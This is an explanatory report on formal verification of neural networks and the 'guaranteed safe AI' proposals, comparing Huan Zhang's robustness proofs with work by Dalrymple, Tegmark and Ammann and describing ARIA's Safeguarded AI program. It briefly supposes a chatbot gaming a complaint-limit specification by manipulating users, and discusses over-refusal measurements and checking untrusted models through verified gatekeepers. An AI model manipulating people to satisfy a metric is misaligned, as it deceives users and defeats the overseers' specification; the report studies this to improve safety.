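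Progress could still be quick. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak created Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool. In 2026 it scored 97% as many points as α,β-CROWN and gave no wrong answers in the main track. However, it relies largely on known techniques and settled only 111 of the 200 transformer problems. The developers of NeuralSAT have also begun work on language models with ZonoGPT, a 2026 method that is subtitled as a step "towards" verifying large GPT models.

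### Proofs for controllers, statistics for language models

Hsieh's slides on his joint project with Zhang, "Formal and Empirical Robustness of Control Systems and LLMs", describe formal verification for control systems but not for language models, where the work consists of attacks, defenses and measurements.

One of those measurements concerns over-refusal, when a chatbot refuses a harmless request, such as one for a dark joke. Hsieh and his colleagues built a test set of 80,000 prompts that look harmful but are not. Across models, the refusal rates for harmless and harmful prompts had a correlation of 0.878, from which Hsieh concluded that most models gain safety by refusing more of both. This finding is useful, but it does not guarantee how a model will respond to any particular prompt. The project had not used proofs for language models, which does not show that Zhang considers such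 proofs impossible.

*Science of Safe AI* (2025) describes the same divide for the wider field. The report summarizes a workshop that Rajeev Alur organized at the University of Pennsylvania in February 2025, with Zhang and Hsieh among several dozen participants. It says that formal verification "suffers from serious scalability challenges" and that strong bounds for language models are hard to achieve in practice. It describes probabilistic guarantees as more feasible for complex systems, but says they can miss rare events and depend on assumptions about which inputs will occur.

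Gagandeep Singh, who runs a separate lab at UIUC, is more optimistic. In the abstract of his June 2026 keynote, *Formal Methods for Frontier AI Systems* (Singh, 2026), he disputes the common view that formal methods are too rigid, complex or unscalable for frontier systems. He reports methods that certify properties such as secure code generation and the risk of catastrophic answers in conversation. In the abstract of *Formal Guarantees for Frontier AI*, he calls formal verification a "necessary foundation" for trustworthy systems and asks for substantial investment in it.

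Both abstracts promise "stronger generalization guarantees" than ordinary evaluations such as benchmarks or red teaming (where testers try to make a model misbehave). In statistics, a generalization guarantee extends a result from a sample to the population it came from. The wording therefore suggests a limit on how often a model fails over a stated distribution of prompts, which is weaker than a proof about every prompt.

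Suppose a tester draws 1,000 conversations at random from such a distribution, and none contains dangerous advice. By the 3/*n* rule for failure-free tests, the failure rate over that distribution is probably below about 0.3%. The calculation needs only the model's answers, so it works equally well for models of any size. It is also more informative than a score on a fixed list of prompts, because the tester knows which other conversations the result covers. But a chatbot that holds a million conversations a day could stay within this limit and still give dangerous advice in nearly 3,000 of them.

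SobolBox, a competition entry that relies on sampling, shows how much the two kinds of guarantee can differ. It tries many points in the input box, searches near the most extreme results, and reports a property as proved if it finds no violation. Its developer describes these answers as high-confidence but unsound. On the safeNLP sentences in 2025, it reported about 816 properties as proved, and 403 of them were false in the recount with a small tolerance. For many of those boxes, a statistical guarantee that nearly every point was safe would probably have been true, but an attacker needs only one unsafe point.

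Some guarantees about language models do cover every case, because they do not depend on analyzing the model. Singh's keynote also covers methods that guide a model's output with formal specifications. A common method checks each word piece before the model adds it and blocks any that would break a given grammar. Every finished output then follows the grammar, whatever the model's size or weights. Singh's seminar abstract, *Formal Methods for Language Model Systems*, extends the idea to agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by using other software, and describes building agents that provably respect limits on privacy or resource use. If all of an agent's email passes through a small program that rejects outside addresses, engineers need to verify only that program.

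*Science of Safe AI* lists a related defense, building the model into a larger system that keeps any harm contained. The safeNLP designers suggest using small verified classifiers as filters in front of larger language models. This is the most promising answer to scale, because the proof no longer grows with the model. It works best for rules that a program can check exactly, such as whether an email address is outside the organization. Dangerous medical advice is harder to recognize, and a filter that relies on a learned classifier to do so can make mistakes.

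## Provably safe AI and the problem of specifying safety

Checking an AI system's actions from outside, as an email filter does, is also central to a family of proposals called guaranteed safe AI. These proposals are meant for far more capable systems than the ones Zhang verifies, and they try to prevent harms that are much harder to define.

### The guaranteed safe AI framework

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, gave the family its name and a common structure. The 17 authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. An AI system qualifies if it comes with a quantitative safety guarantee built from three parts:

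- The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. It must cover every future effect that matters to the specification, and where it is uncertain it should allow for too much rather than too little.
- The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. It should express how much risk society will tolerate, ideally after public deliberation.
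- The verifier shows that the system meets the specification, assuming the world model is right. It may deliver a proof or a limit on the probability of failure.

Without a world model, a verifier can only check how a system's outputs relate to its inputs. It can check a rule like "never recommend more than 10 milligrams", but not "never harm the patient", which depends on what the drug does in the body.

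Errors in the world model weaken the guarantee over time. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model's probability of being wrong at each step is at most ε, a property proved for *n* steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001, this lower bound is 99% for ten steps and 37% for a thousand.

The framework's examples range from practical to very distant. In one, a language model translates a program from C to Rust. The new program must behave like the old one and avoid listed types of security flaw, which programmers already know how to specify. In another, an AI system diagnoses patients. Its specification requires precise diagnoses and effective treatments, and its world model is "a model of the human body", but nobody has either in mathematical form.

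### Tegmark's stronger proposal

Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and co-author of the framework, wants the law to require such guarantees. In an early talk, *Provably Safe AI*, he argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most tasks, should be illegal without quantitative safety bounds. He compared this to the ban on selling drugs whose rate of side effects is unknown. But drug companies get those rates from clinical trials, so the comparison supports requiring numbers more than requiring proof.

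Tegmark's technical plan is to verify ordinary programs instead of large neural networks. A network learns a task, an AI system rewrites what it learned as a program, and a proof shows that the program meets its specification. Tegmark and Ziming Liu tried this by training a small network to do binary addition, automatically extracting a Python program from it, and proving that the program adds all numbers correctly, not only those in the training set. Nobody has to trust the AI that writes such a proof, because a program of about 350 lines can check it.

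In a November talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) reported progress on what he calls vericoding, in which a person writes the formal specification and AI writes both the program and the proof. AI systems succeeded on 82% of the tasks in the programming language Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. When the program already existed and AI only had to prove it correct, the success rate had risen from 68% to 96% in a year.

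### How Zhang's position compares

Zhang is not among the framework's authors. Wyllie closed the 2024 UIUC story by saying that his team would keep working toward "guaranteed safe AI in mission-critical domains", but those are the university writer's words and do not show that he endorses the framework. The two proposals differ from his position on four points:

| | Zhang | Guaranteed safe AI framework | Tegmark's plan |
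|---|---|---|---|
| What is verified | A given network, sometimes with the machine it steers | A whole system and its effects on the world | Programs that AI writes to replace networks |
| Harms covered | Failures in vehicles, medicine, finance and similar uses | Any harm that someone can specify, up to loss of human control | Above all, catastrophes caused by superintelligent AI or its users |
| Who writes the specification | The maker's engineers, by implication | Ideally society, with help from experts and AI | The person who wants the program |
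| Where proof is needed | Safety-critical uses | Systems above some level of risk or capability | All AGI, though he would settle for quantitative bounds |

The deepest difference is in the last row. Zhang's argument for proof depends on what the AI is used for, so a film recommender would not need a proof no matter how capable it was. For Tegmark, an AGI that recommended films would still need safety bounds.

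The positions come closest in Zhang's work on controllers. The equations that predict a drone's next state are a small world model, and the Lyapunov conditions describe what happens to the drone, not just what the network outputs. Dalrymple and colleagues say that writing safety specifications is "routine" in controller design, and their examples include proofs that a drone stays in a safe region.

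Zhang's 2026 CAREER award, a US National Science Foundation grant for early-career faculty, could widen this overlap. The $368,343 project is meant to extend bound propagation to SMT solving, which determines whether any set of values can satisfy a given mix of equations and logical rules. According to its abstract, the project aims to help engineers verify systems that combine "code, physics, and AI models". One example in the abstract is a proof that a self-driving car cannot steer into an obstacle "under modeled operating conditions". Such a proof would cover the car's behavior as well as the network's, but only under the conditions somebody chose to model.

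### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Andrew Dickson, a critic of guaranteed safe AI, argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the world. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Their proof covered bugs in the program, but not the physical process of landing or a defective transistor in the computer. Dickson adds that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of rules, and that a verifier with complete rules would still need accurate data about the starting conditions. The amount of data could be very large, since scientists at Google produced 1.4 petabytes by mapping one-millionth of a human brain.

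Steve Omohundro, Tegmark's co-author on an earlier proposal for provably safe systems, replies that known physics already covers everything in ordinary human experience. He also points out that engineers can design systems that are easy to verify, so they do not have to verify whatever system they are given. His first point helps less than it seems to, because knowing the laws that govern atoms does not make it practical to calculate what a human body will do.

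Nora Ammann, who also co-wrote the framework, gives the better answer that a model can be accurate without being exact. For example, it might specify only that a temperature stays below 50 degrees. A proof that covers every temperature below 50 then holds without anyone knowing the exact temperature. The tutorial by Li and colleagues takes the same approach with drones, allowing for any wind up to a stated limit.

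Ammann would also monitor the system in use and switch to a simpler backup controller if observations stopped matching the model. The verifier then needs to prove only that the backup could still bring the system to safety after the next step or two, which keeps *n* small in the formula above. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained the software-testing library Hypothesis, objects that monitoring would be pointless if the guarantee were real. But the guarantee depends on a model, so engineers have good reason to check that model.

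For machines with well-understood physics, Dickson's objection limits the guarantee but does not make it worthless. Zhang's claim still holds as long as he states the guarantee only for modeled conditions.

Biology is a harder case. Tegmark and Omohundro proposed that DNA synthesis machines should have to prove each sequence safe for humans. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds said that proving this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Dickson notes that a leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes of one very simple cell's life, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

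Ammann replies that it would be enough to show that none of a virus's proteins can get it into a human cell, which would prove that it cannot infect people without simulating a body. She accepts that this test would also block some useful gene therapies and that the full defense she has in mind is beyond current abilities. The test also covers only infection, so a sequence that codes for a poison could pass.

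The same difficulty limits what Zhang can promise in medicine. A verifier could prove that the network in an insulin pump never orders more than a set dose, but proving that the dose is safe for a particular patient would require a reliable model of that patient.

### Can verified programs replace networks?

Hatfield-Dodds likes the idea of having AI write verified software, but denies that it can replace work on AI safety. He expects ordinary programs to perform worse than machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best, so companies will keep using neural networks and someone will still have to make them safe. He also doubts that AI can remain a mere tool, because a user can repeatedly ask it for the best action and have a robot carry it out.

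Tegmark conjectures that the share of a network's knowledge that can be turned into code grows as the network becomes more intelligent. Binary addition is weak evidence for this because people already know how to program it. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) illustrates the likely limit with the example of a physicist, who can usually program a rocket-steering algorithm they have discovered but not the way they recognize their own mother. Much of what people want networks to do, such as spotting pedestrians and reading scans, is more like recognizing a mother than steering a rocket.

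Ammann does not claim that guaranteed safe AI would solve every AI risk. She largely agrees with Hatfield-Dodds that the weights of large models are intractable to reason about. She says the approach would treat a powerful model as untrusted and check its outputs, rather than try to verify its weights.

None of this counts against Zhang, who wants to verify networks rather than replace them. His approach is more useful for perception, where no ordinary program works, but it means he has to deal with the network's size directly.

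### Harms that are hard to define

Even with a perfect world model, developers would have to define what counts as harm. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice turns out to be harmful depends on many facts about the person and the world, and people disagree about borderline cases. Developers could instead forbid advice that the chatbot "believes" is harmful, but they would need a reliable way to read beliefs from a network.

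A measurable substitute can also fail once a system optimizes for it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. If a specification limits the number of user complaints, a chatbot could satisfy it by manipulating people into not complaining.

Tegmark and Omohundro suggest addressing some vaguely defined harms with rules that a program can check. For example, media platforms could keep out large numbers of persuasive bots by requiring proof that each account belongs to a human, though a real person could still post whatever an AI wrote.

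Ammann concedes that guaranteed safe AI is a poor fit for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for safety to be formally specified. For dangerous systems, she would restrict what the AI can communicate. Suppose a problem has exactly one correct answer, and the AI must prove both that its answer is correct and that no other answer is. The AI can then only give that answer or decline, so it can pass on at most one bit of information of its own choosing. This leaves almost no room for manipulation, and nobody has to define manipulation formally. However, the approach works only for questions with one right answer, which excludes nearly all conversation.

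Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where the framework took shape, complains that its advocates cite advanced AI in general when arguing that it is important, but closed, well-understood domains when arguing that it is feasible. Ammann's concessions partly support his complaint. The uses she recommends, such as electrical grids, supply chains and secure software, are close to the ones Zhang has in mind. Zhang's claim does not cover manipulation, because he has never said that anyone could prove a chatbot harmless.

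### What robustness proofs leave out

Zhang faces a specification problem too. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) points out that correctness is often easy to define for ordinary programs but can be unclear for a neural network. Engineers use a network to recognize pedestrians because nobody has a formula for which arrangements of pixels show one.

In *The CAISAR Platform*, Alberti, Bobot and colleagues (2025) describe how researchers have worked around the problem of specifying safety by concentrating on local robustness, which they can state even when nobody can define the right answer.

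Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that such guarantees may offer "more security theater than actual security". A robustness certificate guarantees that no nearby input changes the answer, but not that the answer is right. They give the example of a classifier that returns the same answer for every input, and so would be certified everywhere. A scan reader that always reported "no tumor" would be perfectly robust in this sense. An attacker could also submit an already altered image, and the certificate would then apply to the wrong answer.

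Engineers can avoid this problem on test images, because they know the correct labels, but new scans don't come with labels. Cullen and colleagues also warn that certificates can help attackers by showing them where not to search, and they recommend sharing certificates only with people who have trusted access to the model.

This is the most damaging objection to Zhang's narrower claim. For image recognition and diagnosis, a robustness proof rules out one kind of failure, but the evidence that the network is usually right still comes from testing. The objection has less force in control, where specifications can refer to physical quantities, as *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) notes. One specification for the ACAS Xu networks is directly about safety. It forbids the network from advising that there is no conflict when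 another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

Even a good specification for a neural network can leave out other parts of the program that runs it. Alberti and colleagues point out that software often rescales inputs before they reach the network. If the software multiplies every brightness value by four, a proof that covers changes of up to 0.1 at the network's input covers only changes of up to 0.025 in the original image. Their platform, CAISAR, lets engineers include such steps in the specification.

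Dalrymple and colleagues suggest specifying the whole system instead of each part. "The car never hits anyone" is easier to define than "the detector recognizes every pedestrian". This may be the best way forward for Zhang too, and his CAREER project could supply some of the tools. But a proof about the whole car would need a world model that describes what the car's camera sees when a pedestrian is there. That model would still require a definition of what a pedestrian looks like, which the detector's specification also lacked.

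### When AI writes the proofs

Human labor used to be the main obstacle to verified software, but that is changing fast. In 2024, Omohundro cited experts who expected AI to prove theorems at PhD level by 2026. The machine-checked refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis by OpenAI's AI went well beyond that level. Dickson had already accepted that AI would help with proofs, but the new proofs do not resolve his doubts about modeling and specification.

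The effect on Zhang's work is less direct, because α,β-CROWN already finds its proofs without human help and is limited mainly by computing time. In *Safeguarded AI*, a program plan from May 2026, Ammann hopes that AI will find certificates, such as Lyapunov functions, that take far less computation to check than to find. Checking can still take a lot of computation, though, as the drone proofs by Zhou and colleagues showed.

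Mistakes in specifications also matter more when AI writes the proofs. Suppose a person asks for a program that sorts a list, but specifies only that the output must be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and an AI could prove that it does. The specification also needs to require that the output contain the same items as the input. Ammann expects that as AI takes over the proving, trust will rest mainly on specifications and assumptions, which people will have to understand and audit.

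Her plan is for the Safeguarded AI program at ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. The program has a budget of £59 million, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page. David Dalrymple, the framework's first author, launched the program and is now its technical advisor, and Ammann directs it. The program originally aimed to show that AI could run safety-critical systems under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper".

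The program has since narrowed its aims. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that he had dropped a plan to fund specialized AI for this work because he expected ordinary frontier models to gain many of the needed abilities anyway. ARIA moved the plan's £18 million to tools for modeling and verification. It also canceled a planned funding round for physical applications and made cybersecurity the program's first priority. Ammann writes that international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The program is due to end in late 2027. ARIA advertises rolling funding for cybersecurity on its *Funded projects* page, and its *Opportunity seeds* page still listed the program as open on December 2, 2026.

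Cybersecurity suits the approach because the environment is largely software, which people can describe exactly. The approach has also worked there before. In a program run by DARPA, the US defense research agency, formally verified software withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter.
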